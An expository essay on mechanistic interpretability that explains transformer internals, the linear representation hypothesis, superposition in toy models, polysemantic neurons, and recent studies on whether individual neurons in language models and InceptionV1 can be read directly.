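# Technical problems in interpreting neural networks, and the new ideas they call for

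## What it takes to explain a neural network's internals

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training process adjusts the weights until the program does its task well. Engineers choose the training process and the general layout of the network, but they don't choose the individual weights or know in advance what method the network will use. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what that method is. Mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field most relevant here, studies which quantities a network computes between input and output and how it uses them.

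Researchers who interpret neural networks have an advantage over people who study brains, because they can read every weight, record every activation (the value that a neuron or a whole layer takes on a particular input), rerun the same input as often as they like, and change any number partway through the computation. But these numbers come without labels saying what they mean. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the weights to a compiled computer program, where someone has to work out what the programmer meant from a long list of machine instructions. Unlike a compiled program, though, a neural network's weights were not written by a programmer, so there is no original source code to recover.

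An experiment on a much simpler machine shows how little complete access to a system's internals can be worth. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Enthusiasts had already mapped its 3,510 transistors and all the wiring between them, accurately enough for a simulated chip to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. In one test, Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Those transistors make up general-purpose parts such as adders, which one game happens to need at start-up and another does not, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers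 might well have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

The methods found real structure in the chip, but none led to the account an engineering student can give, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result. Jonas and Kording concede that removing transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip perform one operation at a time instead of a whole game. Even so, having complete data on the chip did not lead them to an explanation.

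### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most interpretability researchers describe them using the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The running vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token that might come next.

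Each layer has two parts. If x is the residual stream as it enters the layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between positions. It consists of several parallel attention heads. For each position, a head compares a "query" vector computed there with a "key" vector from that position and every earlier one, and turns the results into proportions that add up to one. It then combines content from those positions in these proportions and adds it to the stream. Separate matrices determine which positions a head collects from and what it collects.

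The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) handles each position on its own:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ maps the vector to a longer one, typically four times as long. The function σ acts on each entry separately, for instance by setting negative values to zero, and W₂ maps the result back to the original length. The neurons are the entries of the long vector after σ has been applied.

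Because every part only adds to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the heads and MLP layers have written since. Researchers can therefore ask how much each part contributed. The additive design also means that rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, leaves the model's output exactly the same. So there is no reason to expect entry number 500 of the stream to mean anything by itself. In contrast, σ acts on each neuron separately, which gave early researchers some reason to hope that single neurons would be meaningful.

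### Features and the directions hypothesis

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, but researchers dispute how to make this definition more precise. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to that concept. They deliberately leave the kind of structure open. The simplest candidate is a single neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

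If single neurons are the wrong unit, the usual replacement is a direction. An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, and a fixed vector φ picks out one direction in that space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to such directions. How far an activation h extends along φ measures how strongly the feature is present, and features that are present together simply add up:

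h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

The best-known illustration comes from older models that assign a vector to each word, in which "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) caution in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of word vectors scored 75% on a test of such analogies but under 30% on a larger one.

The strong form of the hypothesis says that all features are directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, some of which, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, has a great deal of support, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". They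 want researchers to state the claim for one model, one place in it, one feature and one dataset, and then to ask separately whether a simple weighted sum of the activations can recover the feature and whether the model uses it.

For the first of those questions researchers use a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a property from activations. For the second they have to interfere with the model:

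- Ablation switches a unit off, or fixes its value, to see what changes. Removing transistors from the chip was ablation.
- Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher might take one from "the capital of Italy is" and put it into "the capital of France is", to see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.
- Steering adds a direction to the activations, to push the model's behaviour one way.

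Each of these misses something. The patching example can locate whatever distinguishes Paris from Rome, but it can't show how the model comes to output a city at all, because both prompts have that in common.

A small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello shows how the two questions fit together. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves, then tested whether it kept track of the board. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares did poorly while nonlinear probes did well, so the model appeared to represent the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same model but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", according to whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or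 to the opponent. With this change, the accuracy of linear probes rose from at most 75% to 99.6%. Colour is hard for a linear probe to read because it depends on both ownership and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot combine those two facts in the way required.

Nanda and colleagues then steered the model to check that it used these directions. To turn an opponent's piece into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone.

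### The work, and what would count as finishing it

Features alone do not explain a network. Researchers also want to find circuits, which are sets of units and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. This research programme goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020), which proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that understandable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models.

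*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps. The first is to decompose the network into simpler parts, which need not be the neurons, heads and layers its designers built. The second is to describe what activates each part and what effects its activation has. Each description is a hypothesis, so the third step is to validate it by testing its predictions. If they fail, either the description or the original choice of parts may be wrong. The paper criticises researchers in the field for often skipping this step and presenting hypotheses as conclusions. The Othello probing work reversed the first two steps: researchers started with a concept and then searched for where the model represents it. Two further tasks are difficult enough to count separately: tracing how the parts interact, and extending explanations from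 a few well-studied behaviours to the whole of a large model.

Sharkey and colleagues take understanding a network to mean being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach a practical goal such as controlling it. Not every research team now aims for this in full. Predicting behavior on new inputs is a demanding test because two networks can agree on every example tried so far and still use different methods, one of which fails on other inputs. A good explanation should also predict what happens when someone ablates or steers part of the network.

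Finally, an explanation should indicate what it leaves out. The account that the Othello model works out the board and then uses it to find the legal moves easily passes the steering test. But when Nanda and colleagues looked at the layer where each result first came out right, they found that from about the middle of the game onward, the model often had the legal moves before it had the full board. Steering the board still changed the model's moves in these later positions, so the model was still using the board, but it was evidently using something else too. They suggest that a simpler rule may be enough once the board is crowded and almost any empty square is legal. The steering test alone would not have shown that the account was incomplete.

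### Two framings of one set of activations

Changing "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" was a small change of conceptual framing, meaning the choice of what to count as the parts of a network, what to ask about them and what would count as an answer. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic made a larger change in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, where they studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to keep count of the characters in the current line, compare the count with the line width, and work out whether the next word will fit.

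The researchers started with a dictionary of features learned by a close relative of the sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few items from a large list). Ten of the features tracked the character count. One was active between roughly 35 and 55 characters, another between 45 and 65, and so on along the line. The researchers then averaged the same residual stream activations separately for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a single curve that twists through about six dimensions.

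The ten features and the curve both describe the character count accurately, and the sum of the features follows the curve closely, with slight kinks. But the two descriptions lead researchers to different questions. A researcher working with the features will ask which later features each one activates, and perhaps whether a bigger dictionary would have found twenty, while one looking at the curve will ask why it bends and what the attention heads do to it. Certain heads rotate the curve until it lines up, at a fixed offset, with a similar curve for the line width, and the match is strongest when the line is a certain distance from full. Describing the same operation with features takes a long list of pairwise interactions, a burden that Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

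The curve also has a drawback, because drawing it requires knowing beforehand to plot character count, while the dictionary can be built without that knowledge. A third framing, simpler than either, treats the count as a single direction that the activation moves along as the line fills up. This picture is wrong, even though a linear probe for the count fits very well (an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect). Experiments do not settle the choice between features and curve, either. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for some other count, the model's line-break predictions changed, as expected under both framings.

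Some obstacles to explaining networks are plainly computational. For example, each intervention typically requires a new run of the model, and a large model has far too many parts to test one by one, so faster approximations and more computing power help directly. Other obstacles look conceptual. After surveying years of work on learned dictionaries, Sharkey and colleagues conclude that the field still has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, and more computing power will not produce one.

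The central question about each obstacle in interpretability is whether better tools and more computing will remove it, or whether researchers first need a new idea of what they are looking for. It can be hard to tell which. In the Othello case, a stronger tool hid the need for a better idea, because nonlinear probes read the colours with over 98% accuracy and nothing seemed to be missing. In the line-break case, Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first tried probing and patching without the feature dictionary. They later realised that they had been probing for quantities that the model does not cleanly represent, and they needed the better tool to find out what to look for.

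## Why one neuron can seem to do several jobs

Neurons are the most obvious parts of a network to study, and in image classifiers many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's head. But in *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues reported that neuron 55 in layer 4e of the classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these shared some subtle property, they used a program that adjusts an image until the neuron responds strongly. The resulting images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that connected them.

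Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and researchers can't examine any of them separately.

Olah and colleagues based their explanation on another circuit in the same network. One layer has a neuron for cars, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal instead spreads over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. If the network had trouble telling cars from dogs, the mixture might have been unavoidable, but it had already separated out the cars one layer earlier. Olah and colleagues therefore described polysemantic neurons as "in some sense, deliberate", and they called the phenomenon superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons: as long as cars and dogs don't appear in the same picture,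 a later layer can work out which of them set the neurons off. (Nick Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread it.)

### A model small enough to solve

To find out when sharing pays off, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew every feature in advance. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, which is its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then rebuild it:

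h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i in the m-dimensional space, and the network uses the same directions to read the features back. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is therefore the overlap between two directions, and it gives the amount of feature j that leaks into the reading of feature i. This leak is the interference. The bias b shifts each reading up or down before the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss

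L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how heavily an error on feature i counts.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by giving each of the m most important features its own perpendicular direction and ignoring the rest. The interference from adding another feature always cancels or outweighs the benefit. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. In one experiment by Elhage and colleagues, the network had 20 features to fit into 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was active all the time, the network again represented only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them. The less important features started sharing dimensions first, followed by the most important ones.

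*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through a simple example with two features and one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network stores both in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. Then ReLU(h) gives the first feature and ReLU(−h) gives the second. Both readings are correct unless the features are active together, in which case they cancel and both read as zero. If each is active with probability p, independently of the other, this happens with probability p², and the average squared error is 2p². If the network instead gives f₁ the whole dimension and always answers 0 for f₂, the average squared error is p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, it cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

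The ReLU is essential here because the best linear readout of h explains only half of the variance in each feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that the network recovers accurately.

Elhage and colleagues also studied two features in one dimension, varying the importance of the second from a tenth to ten times that of the first. Depending on importance and sparsity, the trained network stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The outcome changes abruptly because each arrangement has its own loss, and the arrangement with the lowest loss switches where two of the losses cross.

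### Five features in two dimensions

When five equally important features are each active on 5% of inputs, and the network has two dimensions for them, training arranges their directions as a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Suppose that each direction is an arrow of length 1. The overlap between two arrows is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the rest. A bias of −0.309 is just enough to cancel the leak from one neighbour. Numbering the features around the pentagon and giving each active feature the value 1, the network's readings are:

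| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 only | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, its two neighbours receive 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the two features further away receive negative numbers, which the ReLU sets to zero. Feature 1 itself has an output of 0.691 because the bias applies to it too. When features 1 and 3 are both active, each reduces the other's value by 0.809, which leaves 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118. The ReLU sets this to zero, so the network misses both features. Feature 2, which lies between them, is inactive but receives 0.309 from each, so the network wrongly detects it, with an output of 0.309 after the bias.

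Trained networks make up for the loss in the first row by using longer arrows. With arrows of length about 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, the network outputs exactly 1 for a lone feature with value 1 and still outputs zero for its neighbours, but its outputs for smaller values are too low.

The failures matter less when features are sparser. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on about 2% of inputs. If each is active half the time, this happens on 81% of inputs. Not all of these inputs go wrong, since half of the ten possible pairs are neighbours. The pentagon also changes shape when one feature's frequency changes. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more common, the other four directions moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer to it, until the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite arrows and the network dropped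 the rare feature.

In a larger model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the directions formed opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity levels, and triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons at others. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this neatness was at least partly peculiar to their model, and wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Alternative Models of Superposition* shows that dozens of features fit into two dimensions, without any nonlinearity, if the loss counts errors only on the active features. Falsely detecting an inactive feature then adds nothing to the loss, so the network has much less reason to keep directions apart. How many features fit therefore depends on which errors the loss counts, and nobody knows the right loss for a feature inside a language model.

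### Room for many directions

The overlaps in the pentagon are large because it has to fit five directions into two dimensions. A space with m dimensions has at most m directions that are exactly perpendicular, but it can have vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√m, which is 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions, and the chance that they overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). In 10,000 dimensions, the chance of an overlap above 0.1 is therefore at most 4 × 10⁻²² for each pair. Ten billion random directions make about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so most likely none of them overlap by more than 0.1.

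Small overlaps still add up when many features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* bounds the number of dimensions a layer needs when at most k features are active and a fixed linear map has to read all of them accurately. About k² log n dimensions are enough for n features, and nearly that many are necessary. Since n appears only inside the logarithm, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the width of the layer, but doubling the number active at the same time roughly quadruples the width required.

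Shi and colleagues note that a smaller width, around k log(n/k), is enough if the decoder can search for the smallest set of features that would explain the activation. But a transformer layer does not run such a search. It starts by rescaling the residual stream and multiplying it by a matrix, so the bound for linear readouts is probably more relevant.

### Storing features and computing with them

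The toy model only stores features and reads them back, but the layers of a real network must also compute new features from old ones. For example, to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together, since neither name is enough alone. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can compute absolute values in superposition. *Computation in superposition* describes a hand-built network that uses superposition to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. A network trained on the same task learned a partly similar method.

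A network needs many more neurons to compute features than to store them. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues review, considered networks that compute many yes-or-no features, each from a few inputs. The number of dimensions needed to store the answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. But a network of fixed depth with m neurons per layer can compute at most around m²/log m features if it must be able to handle every task of this kind. This is because it has on the order of m² weights, each weight can hold only a limited amount of information, and together they have to specify which inputs every feature depends on. Leaving constants aside, a thousand neurons per layer could compute something like 100,000 features. That is still a hundred times the number of neurons, but the limit does not grow exponentially as it does for storage.

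Results of this kind show what is possible, but trained networks that do it are harder to find. One candidate was a small model by Braun and colleagues (2025), in which 50 neurons appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs. Its loss was lower than it would have been if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the others, which looked like evidence of computation in superposition.

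*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the advantage to an accident in the setup. The model's noisy residual stream mixed the inputs slightly, so the network was in effect learning to output ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is the mixing matrix. The advantage grew with the size of M and vanished when the researchers removed M. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M was strongest. The network apparently used its neurons to fit part of the mixing rather than to compute 100 functions. Other networks may still compute in superposition, but this one no longer seems to be an example, and researchers already had few examples of trained networks that do.

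### Linsefors's case for uncrowded neurons

If storing information takes few resources and computing with it takes many, superposition may suit some parts of a transformer better than others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. She limits this to well-trained networks at or near full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

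One of Linsefors's reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If the stream is crowded, each MLP layer's input already contains some noise, and crowded neurons would add more to the input of later layers. A network could use some of its neurons to clean up the errors, but she thinks this would probably not be worthwhile.

She also argues that the stream has a much greater need for compression. This is plausible given the layout of a transformer. With the usual four neurons per stream entry in each MLP layer, a model with 50 layers has 200 neurons writing to the stream for every entry in it, whereas layers don't share neurons. Linsefors also points to an experiment that split a model's MLP weights into simpler components and found fewer active components than neurons. This is the only measurement among her reasons, and its value depends on whether the method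 finds the right components. Her other reasons are about what training would favour, and they depend on how much noise a trained network can tolerate, which has to be tested by experiment.

Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, but Linsefors argues that they can do this without superposition. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the weights of an MLP layer that stores any chosen list of facts, with no training. Storing F facts takes on the order of F log F weights, which is the best rate that information theory allows. The number of weights, not the number of neurons, therefore limits how many facts the layer can store. With 1,000 entries in the stream and 4,000 neurons, a layer has about 8 million weights, or 2,000 per neuron.

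Whether a layer like this uses superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If every fact is a feature, the layer has far more features than neurons, and superposition follows from the definition. But a fact could be a combination of features, just as the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one object among a million. Each neuron might then have a single, fairly broad meaning, even though the facts far outnumber the neurons. Garcia and colleagues' formula can't show which description fits a trained model, since training may produce quite different weights.

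### Polysemanticity and its possible causes

*Zoom In* argued that neurons look polysemantic, that networks use superposition, and that superposition is why neurons look polysemantic. The evidence for these three claims varies greatly in strength. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the observation (polysemanticity) with its proposed explanation (superposition).

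Researchers have repeatedly seen neurons respond to unrelated inputs, in both language models and image classifiers. Whether such a neuron has several jobs can depend on whether we judge it by its inputs or by its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper, so it has one job if judged by its effect. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

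The evidence that networks use superposition is firm in toy models, where researchers can compare the directions with features they chose. For large language models the evidence is indirect. Part of it is that a model can recognise far more things than there are entries in a typical residual stream, which has a few thousand. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* adds an argument from how models improve with size. The average squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so if interference is the main source of error, a model's loss should be inversely proportional to its width. In the paper's toy model, this happens under strong superposition for a broad range of feature frequencies. Under weak superposition, the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do too. The analysis suggests that real language models have strong superposition, but it does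 not explain why, and other causes could produce a similar curve.

The causal claim has the weakest support. Superposition among a layer's neurons would make some of them polysemantic, because the layer would represent more features than it has neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest example, from Shi and colleagues, two features have perpendicular directions, each aligned with its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. And if Linsefors is right that superposition occurs only in the residual stream, polysemantic neurons must have some other cause. One possibility is leakage, in which unrelated features sometimes weakly activate a neuron with a single job because it reads from a stream full of overlapping directions.

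A neuron can also come to represent several features by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. Training starts from random weights, so each feature begins with a slightly stronger connection to one neuron than to the others. Some training pressures, such as a penalty on the total size of the activations, strengthen the strongest connection until that neuron represents the feature almost alone. If two features happen to start with their strongest connections to the same neuron, training does not always separate them, even when many other neurons are free.

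This explanation and superposition make different predictions about wider networks. If features share neurons because a layer has fewer neurons than features, the sharing should stop once there is a neuron for every feature. Chance collisions would continue in much wider layers. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of starting on the same neuron, so about five pairs will do so. Reducing the expected number to one would take nearly 5,000 neurons, or about 50 per feature.

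## Whether neurons can be read directly

If chance, leakage or examining only a narrow range of inputs can make a neuron seem more mixed than it is, some neurons may be easier to read than is still widely believed. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe neurons as often responding strongly to several concepts that a person would see as unrelated. But during 2026 several teams returned to individual neurons in modern language models and reported that they could work with these neurons directly.

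Reading neurons directly would save researchers from training a second network to interpret the first. It would also remove a source of error, since a sparse autoencoder only approximates the model's activations and leaves an unexplained remainder. Neurons avoid this problem because their activations are the values the model itself computes with. But they are only useful if a manageable number of them accounts for a given behaviour and people can work out what each one does.

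### Circuits built from neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. They suspected that earlier work on circuits had been unfair to neurons because it had compared learned features with the entries of an MLP layer's output. Those entries come after the multiplication by W₂, so each one mixes all the neurons in the layer. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before W₂ instead, the circuits they found were about 100 times smaller.

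Their main test was subject–verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers ranked neurons by their influence on this preference, using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They took the highest-ranked neurons as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs. The measure m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and calculated

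faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the model's full preference. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons and leaving the others free. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the same formula then gives 0.

The results also depended on how neurons were ranked. A standard method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and adds up the effects. This took ten backward passes through the model in the study, and it can be noisy in deep networks. Another method, RelP, treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a number that stays fixed for a given sentence, so it can score every neuron in one backward pass. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger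 than SAE circuits when ranked with integrated gradients, but the gap closed with RelP, and about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results in both directions.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons strongly influenced the answer. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used learned features to find the same six groups in a different model. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Steering a single neuron from the "say a capital"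 group was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried.

The researchers chose these 23 of the 257 neurons because they were readable, so the experiment doesn't show what role the other 234 play. Connections are even harder to read. In the agreement task, preserving a little over 80% of the model's preference took about 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group the neurons.

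### The old image model again

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied much of the original evidence for polysemantic neurons. When he and his colleagues first studied the original model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added architectural changes that engineers have since devised to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the new version are easy to interpret.

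He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable, even the small ones, which should be the hardest to read if a network stores unrelated things together when it runs out of neurons. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, whereas a large one has separate neurons for many specific kinds. Real images let a network that is short of neurons fall back on broader categories like this, which the basic toy models of superposition lacked because their features were independent of each other. Cammarata's result is good evidence that image classifiers use these categories, although it comes from one family of models and depends on his judgement of what is readable.

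He has also changed his interpretation of the famous examples. In the car circuit, Olah and colleagues assumed that later neurons could recover the car from the dog neurons that carry its signal. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, MIT Technology Review reported in October that he now thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape found in both. Olah and colleagues had looked for such a shared property and had not seen one.

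Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern extends to a neighbouring pattern, and then to a neighbour of that one. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would list two patterns with nothing in common. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 in its original form, which still produces messy deep layers, and found that even the least readable neurons he could find had spread to neighbouring patterns.

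A chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so a plausible chain invented afterwards proves little about this idea. Snapshots of the network during training are better evidence because they show whether the steps happened and in what order. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way. Even a true history may not help predict what else a neuron responds to. For example, someone who knows that a neuron detects "iy" would be unlikely to guess that it also responds to "do it yourself".

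*Media Monitor* gives two sceptical reactions from the same MIT Technology Review report. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata does present the essay as a working hypothesis. Potts's criticism seems fair for the claims about why neurons mix things, but other researchers can repeat the experiment of retraining InceptionV1.

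### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles do mainly one thing, though many of them also respond to a few closely related things. Around 7% do two related things, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. An OpenAI project he started in 2023 had counted only 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

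A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Poles matter because neurons in most current language models work a little differently from the formula for an MLP layer given earlier. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and its activation on an input vector x is

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The g weights therefore act as a gate. If g·x is 3 and u·x is −2, the gate is open and the activation is about −5.7. If g·x is −3 instead, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is about 0.28. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is the activation and w is a fixed vector, the neuron's column in W₂. A positive activation pushes the stream along w and a negative one pushes it the opposite way, so a neuron can do a different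 job with each sign.

Counting poles instead of neurons makes a high score easier to reach, because a neuron with two unrelated poles counts as two successes, while an older study would have called it polysemantic. The score also depends on the threshold below which researchers ignore activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period, so it appears to have a single job only if the threshold is strict. Researchers can also underestimate how interpretable a neuron is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until the researchers saw that in many of those cases the next word was "boat". Their tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

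Cammarata replies that the exact percentage matters much less than why things share a neuron. That is a good answer if the argument is about superposition, but it is less helpful to an auditor who needs the percentage at one particular threshold to know how often a neuron's label will mislead. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) says it will next test the 90% figure with its own labelling study.

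### How much the weak activations carry

Researchers can test which activations are too weak to matter by removing them and measuring how much worse the model gets. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this at Goodfire in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons. For each token and layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. They also report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

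The loose ends that made jobs hard to count therefore seem to contribute little to the model's average performance. But inneratom-ai points out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert unchanged, a shared one that is active for every token. Counting its neurons, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If researchers rank all the active neurons together, they can keep just 12% and the loss rises by at most 2.9%.

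The group also ran a similar test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, a family of dense models, which have no experts, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. Although the share falls, the number of neurons needed still grows with model size. The finding therefore extends beyond one model, but in a weaker form.

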